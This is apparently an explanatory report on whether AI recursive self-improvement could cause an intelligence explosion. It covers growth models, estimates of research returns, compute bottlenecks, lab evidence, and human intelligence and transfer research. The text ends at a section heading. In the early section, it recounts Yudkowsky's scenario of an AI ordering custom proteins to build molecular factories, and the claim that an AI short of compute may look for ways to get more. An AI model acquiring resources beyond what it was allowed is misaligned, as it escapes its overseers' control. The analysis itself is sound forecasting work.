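Yudkowsky introduces this question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Yudkowsky writes k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until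 the team shut the reactor down.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each generation takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of other atoms. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the delay limited how fast it could grow. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI might rewrite a program in a day, while a new chip factory takes years, so equal returns on the two would lead to very different speeds.

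Fermi had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself once the pile had between 56 and 57 layers of bricks. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to make such a calculation for AI. He hopes only to find out whether k for AI research is below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

If k is below 1, the result is an intelligence fizzle, in which millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one would. The argument for a fizzle is that performance on most tasks grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose an AI does 1,024 units of work on improving itself and gains 10 units, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. If it adds those 10 units to the original work, the gain becomes 10.01402. Adding 10.01402 units instead of 10 raises the gain only to 10.01404, and further rounds change almost nothing.

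This calculation assumes that a unit of performance is worth one unit of work. Performance may be more like a chess rating, where a few points can separate a player who finds the winning move from one who doesn't. If each extra unit of performance doubled the research an AI could do in an hour, a gain of 10 units would multiply its research by 1,024. Logarithmic returns therefore lead to a fizzle only if small gains in performance produce small gains in research.

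If k is slightly above 1, Yudkowsky expects "intelligence combustion", in which growth speeds up gradually as AI systems become cheaper and do more of the work, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades even though people constantly reinvest their discoveries, and doing the thinking on silicon chips might not change this. A single AI would also contribute very little compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

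The third scenario, the intelligence explosion, needs a k far above 1 and a short wait between generations. Besides citing the evolutionary record, Yudkowsky argues for it on the grounds that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Farming and science supported more farmers and scientists, but nobody could use the gains to get faster neurons. An AI could buy faster processors or rewrite its own algorithms. In his scenario, by the time the AI has used up these quick improvements, it is clever enough to predict the structures of proteins. It orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to make molecular factories, which build better computers. AlphaFold has since made great progress on predicting protein structures but can't do any of the other steps, so the abilities don't have to arrive together.

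Yudkowsky says uranium is a poor model for AI in one respect, because a reactor doesn't push out a rod that absorbs its neutrons, but an AI short of computing power may look for ways to get more.

### The growth model

Economists now put the question in terms of a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their more complicated models on it. In its simplest form:

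growth rate of A = c × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

A is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power for the same performance. L is the amount of research labour, and c sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions one easy idea that is now used up, removing duplicated text from training data. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by the same number of researchers by about 29%.

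AI labour changes this, because it runs on the software it improves. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. If labour doubles, efficiency can double r times before progress falls back to its earlier pace. If r is 1.2, doubling labour produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which supply 1.2 doublings of labour for the next round. If r is 0.8, each round adds fewer doublings of labour than the one before.

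Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2<sup>0.1</sup> times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. The difference looks trivial at first, but it builds up. If the first doubling takes a year and β is 0.5 throughout:

| Doublings of efficiency | Years with AI labour, λ = 0.6 | Years with AI labour, λ = 0.4 | Years with fixed labour |
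|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 75 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 2,470 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years, though a real laboratory would run into physical limits long before that. In the second case, r is below 1, which rules out an explosion. Progress keeps slowing down, but it is still far faster than with a fixed number of researchers.

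A higher c shortens every doubling by the same proportion and has no effect on r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction between rapid and self-amplifying progress, and points out that self-amplifying progress can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. With an r of 1.2, a laboratory that took 12 months for one doubling would take 11.2 months for the next. Errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide a difference that small.

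The feedback may also stay hidden until AI does a large share of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year, with tenfold growth from efficiency and 2.5-fold from the computing power available to run them, while human research effort grew about 4%. If 100 people do research and AI systems contribute as much as one more person, then at these rates the total rises from 101 people's worth of research to 129 after one year and 733 after two.

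That calculation assumes that enough AI researchers of ordinary ability can replace a brilliant person. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Where the compact and distributed models enter

The growth formula has no term for how minds are organised, so the compact and distributed models affect it through the share of research tasks that a gain improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

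Suppose AI research consists of 100 equally important tasks, and doubling the output of any one raises total research effort by about 0.7%. If a new version of the AI is twice as good at all 100, research effort doubles. If it is twice as good at only 80, effort rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74. In the growth formula, this reduces λ from 0.6 to 0.48. With a β of 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.96, so each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. Progress accelerates only if the gains reach at least 84 of the 100 tasks, or more if the tasks are weak links.

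This is the compact model's main advantage. A better general algorithm should improve all 100 tasks, while a separate skill may improve only one.

The advantage may not extend to β. If one short algorithm does everything, researchers have only one thing to improve and may soon use up the best ideas. In a system with thousands of separate parts, each discovery adds little, but good discoveries may take longer to run out because there are more parts to improve.

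#### How separate skills could still produce an explosion

An AI doesn't need every human skill to speed up AI research. Suppose general intelligence consists of 5,000 separate skills and AI research uses 50 of them, such as writing code, designing experiments and diagnosing failed training runs. A laboratory can invest in those 50 first. An AI that is better at writing code then helps the laboratory build one that is better at designing experiments, and vice versa.

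Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model. They call the abilities that contribute to AI research "narrow" and those that produce value in the rest of the economy "broad". Only the narrow ones affect whether software efficiency accelerates. AI systems could therefore quickly get better at improving their own software while remaining poor at nursing or running a hotel.

The laboratory would then have a huge supply of research labour for the other 4,950 skills. Hanson objects that no single project could improve thousands of modules, but this carries less weight if the project has a million tireless researchers. The researchers would still need data for each skill, and much of the data for nursing has to come from patients.

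The 50 research skills would not all improve equally, either. AI helps most with work that a computer can check quickly. It can rewrite the code that runs on a chip and immediately measure whether the new version is faster, but it may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new architecture is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. After that, further acceleration has to come from the slower kinds of research.

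An explosion under the distributed model therefore requires AI to become good at every research skill that would otherwise hold back the rest. Fifty may also be too low. Choosing a promising experiment can depend on knowledge of statistics, hardware and many failed projects, and nobody has a complete list of what good researchers know.

#### How a short algorithm could still lead to a plateau

Sorting has a short and very general algorithm. The same program can put names, prices or dates in order. But the best algorithms leave little room for improvement. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons, approximately, in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in the 1940s, needs about 19 million, so a superintelligence could reduce that number by less than 3%.

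A general learning algorithm might have a similar limit. The first AI researchers to work on it might make it ten times as efficient in a year, and their successors might find only a few percent left to gain. Those gains would still transfer to every task, but they would be tiny. In the growth formula, β would rise sharply as efficiency approached the limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that increasing difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

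Someone who agrees with Byrnes could accept all this and reply that the limit is far above human ability. Byrnes expects his core algorithm to lead to superintelligence after very little research, even if the AI never works on itself. For him, r matters less than the level at which progress stops. But if the best possible algorithm were only slightly better than the brain's, further progress would have to come mostly from more computers, data and copies of the AI.

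### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Tadepalli compares their range with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

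| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

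Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI researchers duplicate one another's work more than people do, perhaps because they are copies of the same model, λ will be lower and so will r.

Tadepalli's own figure shows how fragile the estimates are. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r just above 1. He measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Earlier estimates used the cost of training, but he prefers the cost of running a model because it determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

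Other estimates of efficiency growth would change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year, counting every stage of development. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff, that would give an r of about 2.7. But the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found to help equally at every scale raise efficiency by only about 9% a year, for an r of about 0.1. The low figure matters because a software explosion is supposed to happen with a fixed number of computers, while the transformer's largest gains came with more computing power.

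Tadepalli also separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers supplies the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that an AI completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. If people do 50% of the work now, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more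 computing power.

On these figures, capability easily passes its test, with a return of 3.45 where anything above 1 is enough, while efficiency barely passes. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations from the ranges he considered plausible, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations, and uncertainty about how fast it grows mattered more than all the other inputs together.

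Tadepalli's capability estimate ranks all research tasks by length and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. This assumption also suits the compact model. Under the distributed model, an AI might complete a ten-hour programming job but fail at a half-hour decision about which project to abandon. Tests made up mostly of software tasks would then overstate how much research the AI could take over.

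Tadepalli acknowledges two other omissions. His model doesn't include AI systems whose judgement about research is far better than any human's, which could make an explosion easier. It also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent one.

### Computing power for experiments

An AI that thinks of a new training method still has to test it. If a million AI researchers share a fixed number of chips, most of them may spend their time waiting. They could use that time to think, and run one well-designed experiment instead of ten careless ones.

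Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They used the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that Jones and Tonetti apply to tasks in the economy. In their model, the condition for an explosion depends on it as follows:

- Above 1, the limited supply of chips doesn't change the condition, so λ still has to be larger than β.
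- At exactly 1, computing power reduces the effect of extra labour. If it has a weight of one third, a λ of 0.6 acts like 0.4, and the accelerating case in the first table becomes the slowing one.
- Below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause one.

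Their data consisted of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they examined how strongly the companies shifted from staff to chips. Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour can readily replace computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growing size of the best models. If the leading model takes ten times as much computing power to train as its predecessor, so does an experiment at close to full scale. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

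The same 27 observations therefore support both sides, and they are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. The elasticities would be the same under any other constant ratio, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, especially the second, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

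Supporters of a software explosion reply that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. That helps if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same ability. It doesn't help if each test needs nearly as much compute as training the latest model, because the laboratory will use the more efficient algorithm to train a better model on the same chips, and each test will still need most of them.

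A laboratory can get around this if small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. The transformer shows how hard that could be, because its advantage over older networks was modest at small scale but became enormous as the networks grew.

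### Evidence from AI laboratories

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research for economists to attempt a more direct test. Cunningham and colleagues asked how much a small improvement in an AI increases the research that produces the next improvement. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

They estimated that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assumed that research effort and efficiency had both been tripling each year, which gives an r of 1. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the extra 4.5 points must then roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

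For comparison, they used two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have to rise more than ninefold.

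The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of about 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Even an accurate figure for individual tasks would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs computing power.

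However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. They conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but might soon.

The other evidence that AI was becoming more useful also comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code may not mean better code. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that went to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company found the AI valuable, but it doesn't measure what the AI accomplished.

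A test of research judgement is more relevant to whether AI could take over the less routine tasks. Anthropic compared its AI models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If this result holds up outside Anthropic, AI is improving at one of the skills people most often expect to remain a bottleneck.

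Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's staff divided the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. These ratings, too, are self-reported.

Even accurate ratings would measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research moves. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. Anthropic also published only the totals, so outside researchers can't tell from the ratings whether Claude improved through one general advance or many separate ones. With ratings for each of the 378 categories, they could check whether automation rose in nearly all of them together or mostly in coding.

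## What human test scores and training studies show

Psychologists have long had people's separate scores on many different mental tasks, which Anthropic did not publish for Claude. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that these scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, people with above-average verbal skills also tend to have better memories and to be better at spatial puzzles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that one score exactly predicts the other.

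A researcher can summarise such scores with a single number for each person, a weighted total that captures as much of the variation between people as one number can. Statisticians call this total the first principal component, and psychologists use it, or a closely related measure, as the general factor, *g*. With ten unrelated tests, it would capture only about a tenth of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically captures 40% to 60% in human data.

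Spearman thought that one cause produced the pattern. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* quotes his claim that every kind of mental work shares "one fundamental function (or groups of functions)". He thought the rest of each ability was specific to that ability.

These correlations seem to favour the compact model. If one function contributes to every mental task, improving it will improve performance on all of them. The general factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work, not only on tests. But Spearman only observed who did well on which tests. He did not test whether improving someone's "fundamental function" raised their scores, and minds organised differently could produce the same correlations.

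### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, proposed an explanation that doesn't require a general ability. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small independent elements, such as pieces of knowledge and simple mental processes. Each person is strong in some elements and weak in others by chance. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500.

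Any two tests then share about 250 elements. Half of what determines a person's score on the first test also helps determine their score on the second, so the scores correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. If each test drew on 30% of the pool instead, the correlation would be 0.3.

Now suppose a psychologist gives ten of these tests to a large group of people. When k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component captures this share of the variation:

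share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, the first component captures 5.5/10, or 55%, of the variance, and each of the other nine captures only 5%. The psychologist would see one dominant factor, well within the range for real human data, and might look in the brain for a single cause that doesn't exist, since each element affects only about half of the tests.

Real scores are less uniform than this. In a Scottish study of ten tests, correlations ranged from 0.16 (between memory for word pairs and memory for spatial positions) to 0.62 (between two tests of working quickly with symbols). Thomson's model can reproduce such differences if some tests overlap more than others, and statisticians extended it in 2009 to allow for several factors.

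### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's elements do not affect each other. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, a model in which separate abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes the next book easier to read. In the model, the abilities start out uncorrelated but correlate by adulthood.

In a simple version of the model, each ability eventually settles at this level:

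level = own capacity + M × (sum of the levels of all the other abilities)

The capacities are independent, and M measures how much each ability boosts the others. With ten abilities and an M of only 0.075, the adult levels correlate at about 0.5. Although nobody was born with a general ability, the first component again captures 55% of the variation.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because the tests share some processes, but they give a special role to executive processes, which direct attention and keep a goal in mind. Nearly every test needs these, while vocabulary matters mainly in verbal tests. A person who loses track of the question will get it wrong however many words they know, so executive processes act as a bottleneck, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's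 economy.

All three explanations do without a single general ability, but none of them implies that training one ability improves only that ability. In the version of Thomson's model above, if practising one test strengthened all 500 of its elements equally, every other test would gain about half as much. In the mutualism example, a lasting gain of 10 points in one ability would eventually raise each of the other nine by about 2 points, so the other nine together would gain more than the trained ability. If process overlap theory is right, better control of attention could help with almost every mental task. A person can therefore reject Spearman's explanation and still expect a lot of transfer.

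### The case for a real cause

According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, psychologists usually interpret the general factor, *g*, as reflecting a real attribute of people that affects their performance on all the tests. The alternative is that *g* is a consequence of the scores, just as a stock market index is a consequence of share prices and can summarize them well without affecting them.

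Those who think the general factor, *g*, has a real cause point out that it hardly depends on which tests are used. Krakauer cites a comparison in which independently designed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. If *g* were an accident of the tests, we might expect different tests to give different results.

However, Thomson's model also predicts this agreement. If each test draws on a random half of the elements, two separate sets of ten tests will each use nearly the whole pool. In the example above, people's totals on the two sets would correlate at 0.91, or at 0.95 with twenty tests in each set. The link between *g* and success at work has a similar explanation, since a job may use many of the elements that the tests use.

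Defenders of *g* can fairly object that nobody has listed Thomson's elements, and that a model with a thousand unidentified parts can fit almost any set of correlations. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that the sampling model is hard to dismiss, because it seems impossible to design a test that measures only one thing. For example, an arithmetic problem written in words also tests reading.

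Researchers have also suggested possible causes, such as faster mental processing and more efficient neurons. Testing these suggestions could in principle settle the argument. If making a person's neurons more efficient improved all their abilities together, that would be much better evidence than more correlations. Nobody can do this, but researchers have tried to improve general ability through practice.

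### Brain training, chess and music

Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than other people. Some researchers have concluded that chess and music lessons make children more intelligent, as Sala and Gobet (2017) describe in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, but intelligent children may be more likely to take up chess or keep playing. To test whether lessons raise intelligence, researchers have to give them to some children and compare those children with similar ones who did something else.

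Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that training on one task transfers to another only to the extent that the two share elements. On this theory, analytic geometry should help a student with calculus, because the subjects overlap, but Latin grammar should not. Thorndike later helped originate the sampling explanation of *g*. The two ideas fit together, since shared elements would explain both why test scores correlate and how far training spreads.

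*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) reviews the modern evidence in a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier meta-analyses. It covers 332 samples totalling 21,968 people. Many had practised working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Others had played video games, studied music or chess, or played games that combine mental and physical exercise.

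The researchers called gains on tasks similar to the training "near transfer" and gains on tasks with little in common with it "far transfer". After working-memory training, other memory tests measured near transfer, and tests of reasoning, language or mental speed measured far transfer. The figures below are in standard deviations, each equal to 15 points on an IQ scale, so 0.12 is a little under 2 points.

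| Studies included | Near transfer from working-memory training | Far transfer from all kinds of training |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only studies with active controls | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active controls, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

People in an active control group also do something demanding, so both groups have a similar reason to expect improvement. The correction for publication bias accounts for researchers being more likely to publish studies that find an effect. With both precautions, the results still showed near transfer but no longer showed far transfer.

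Sala and colleagues think that even the near transfer probably came from people learning how to do a certain type of memory task, not from better memory. Working memory and reasoning correlate strongly, so a real improvement in working memory should also have raised scores on the reasoning tests.

These results suggest that a few weeks of exercises improve something narrower than general ability. They also count against the simplest version of Thomson's model, in which all pairs of tests overlap equally. If practice had strengthened elements from a common pool, reasoning scores should have risen as much as scores on the untrained memory tests.

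Mutualism is harder to rule out. In the example with ten abilities, a gain of 0.19 in memory would eventually raise each of the other abilities by less than 0.04, or about half an IQ point. These gains would also take time to develop, but Sala and colleagues counted only results from immediately after training.

They call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", which goes further than their evidence. Only three of the chess samples had active controls. The typical study also had about 20 people in each group, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect, though combining hundreds of samples makes up for much of that. Researchers still disagree about the result. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed a later review of music lessons by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit after correcting what it considers an inconsistent separation of near from far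 transfer. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* calls far transfer "still hotly debated". But the average effect of the programmes tested so far is clearly small, if there is one.

### What a year of school adds

Schooling is a much larger investment than a course of memory exercises, and it does raise test scores. It is difficult to measure by how much, because children who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 results from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

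| Comparison | People | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores who then had different amounts of education | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

The average across the results was 3.4 points. One of the studies used a Norwegian reform of the 1960s that added two years of compulsory school, starting at different times in different places. Researchers could therefore compare young men who had to stay in school with others who did not. They estimated that each extra year raised scores by 3.7 points on the test the men took when they entered military service.

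The benefit can last. In the studies of changes in the law, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no sign that it shrank with age, even among people of about 70. It is less certain that the largest benefit in the table lasts, because the children in those studies averaged only about 10 years old and nobody had checked whether they kept their advantage as adults.

The smallest figure may be too large. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* criticises the studies that compare people with similar earlier scores. Suppose two 16-year-olds get the same score, but one is more able and had a bad day. That student is more likely to go to university and to score higher later, so researchers will attribute to university a difference that existed beforehand. Allowing for this kind of measurement error reduces the estimated effect of higher education.

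Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that schooling raised scores in every broad type of ability they examined, including reasoning. These gains need not be the far transfer that brain training fails to produce, because schools teach many things. A pupil who learns new words in English, practises mental arithmetic in mathematics and gets used to abstract problems in science can raise her IQ without any of these lessons helping with the others. Among the children on either side of the cutoff date, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Very few of the studies measured a general factor, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether schooling had raised *g* or a set of specific skills.

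### General ability or specific skills?

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) had earlier tried to answer this question in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at age 11. At about 70, the participants took ten tests of memory, reasoning, mental speed and other abilities. These are the ten tests whose correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.62.

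The researchers compared three explanations of why people with longer schooling scored higher at 70, after allowing for their scores at 11. In the first, schooling raised *g*, which raised all the test scores. In the second, schooling raised *g* and also improved some skills directly. In the third, it improved only specific skills. They used a statistic that falls as an explanation fits the data more closely and rises as it becomes more complex, so lower values are better. The third explanation had the lowest value, 53,496, compared with 53,506 for the second and 53,515 for the first.

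In the winning model, schooling had a direct link to seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was with remembering the details of a story, where each extra year of school was associated with a gain equivalent to about 2 IQ points. For the other six, the gain was about 0.8 to 1.6 points. Schooling had no clear link to the remaining three tests, which all involved holding numbers, letters or positions in working memory.

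Spearman, who believed in a general ability he called *g*, wrote in 1927 that education had a dominant influence on specific abilities but "little if any" on *g*.

The evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. The three explanations fit almost equally well by other measures. Schooling may also have raised general ability in young adults, and the effect may have worn off by age 70. The only childhood measure was a single test, which can't have captured all the differences between the children. Relying on one test probably did not produce the result, though. If the children who stayed in school were more able in ways the test missed, schooling would have appeared to raise general ability, and the first explanation would have fit better.

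### Why people differ and how a mind works

Spearman's correlations concern why some people do better than others, while the compact and distributed models concern how a mind can do the tasks at all. Running requires legs, but nearly everyone has two, so the number of legs explains almost none of the difference between fast and slow runners. In the same way, if all human brains use one learning algorithm and it works equally well in everyone, it will not produce any correlation between people's test scores, even if they could not learn anything without it.

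A general factor can appear even when improving one skill does not improve the others. Suppose 1,000 computers each run the same ten unrelated programs and differ only in processor speed. The fastest computer will be the fastest at all ten tasks, and the general factor will capture all of the variation. But improving one program will not improve the other nine. Similarly, the general factors that researchers have found in the scores of AI systems do not by themselves show that improving one skill will improve others.

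A strong general factor therefore means that people differ in something, or in many overlapping things, that matter for a wide range of tasks. We can't infer from it whether a simple algorithm is responsible, or how much anyone could gain by improving that algorithm. People also vary only within the human range, so even if a single cause explained every difference between them, we would not know what would happen if an engineer doubled that cause.

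Training studies are more relevant to returns, because researchers change something and see what else improves. They count against the idea that practice at one demanding task makes people better at all the others. But a child who takes chess lessons uses the learning algorithm she already has to acquire new content. Byrnes expects large gains from a better algorithm, and neither schooling nor memory exercises have given anyone a new one, so he could accept every result in this section.

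The simple-learner model fits the results most easily. It predicts that someone who learns unusually well will do well in many subjects, and that a lesson will mostly improve the skill it teaches. Sala and colleagues similarly suggest that people who excel in several fields do so because they learn faster, rather than because they carry skills from one field to another. Thomson's supporters can reply that if people differ in hundreds of elements that ordinary practice doesn't reach, their scores will correlate and their lessons still won't transfer. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would have to improve how a person learns, teach that person several unrelated subjects, and see whether all of them became easier.

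## What brains, genes and human evolution suggest

Nobody knows how to improve a person's ability to learn, but natural selection once did something similar in apes. Around six million years ago, the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees were a single species. Of its living descendants, only humans study chemistry. If evolution produced this difference by improving one learning algorithm, that supports the compact model. The support is weaker if evolution added many separate abilities, or if people owe most of their success to what earlier people discovered.

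### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

Byrnes's view of the cortex as a mostly uniform learning algorithm goes back to the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued in 1978 that the cortex consists of small columns of neurons that all perform the same basic operation. He thought that one region handles sight and another handles hearing because they receive different signals.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested this with newborn ferrets. They cut the nerves that carry signals from the ears to the auditory part of the brain, and nerves from the eyes grew in to replace them. As the ferrets matured, many neurons in the auditory cortex began to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In 2000, the team reported on ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. Using the normal hemisphere, the ferrets learned to go to one spout when they saw a light and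 another when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light.

The auditory cortex had learned to process visual input, which is hard to explain if it evolved only for sound. But the rewired ferrets had blurrier vision than normal ones, and their neurons formed a less orderly map of angles. The experiment also swapped one sense for another, and seeing and hearing may have more in common with each other than either has with planning a journey.

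Cortical regions do differ in structure. The layer that receives most of the incoming signals is thick in the visual cortex and hard to find in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Neurons near the front of the human brain also have many more connections than those in the visual cortex. Byrnes can reply that these are different settings of one algorithm, much as engineers use larger or smaller versions of the same neural network. Neuroscientists don't yet know enough about what the circuits compute to tell whether he is right.

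The brain also has circuits that work with little or no learning. A foal can walk within hours of birth. Newborn babies prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces, which some psychologists take as evidence of an evolved face-recognition module. Yoichi Sugita tested this idea by raising monkeys for six months to two years without letting them see a face. In 2008 he reported that they still preferred pictures of faces to those of other objects. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised in a similar way had not developed the areas of cortex that normally specialise in faces. An interest in faces may therefore be innate, while the cortex learns the rest, much as it would in Cannell's universal learning machine.

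### A large primate brain

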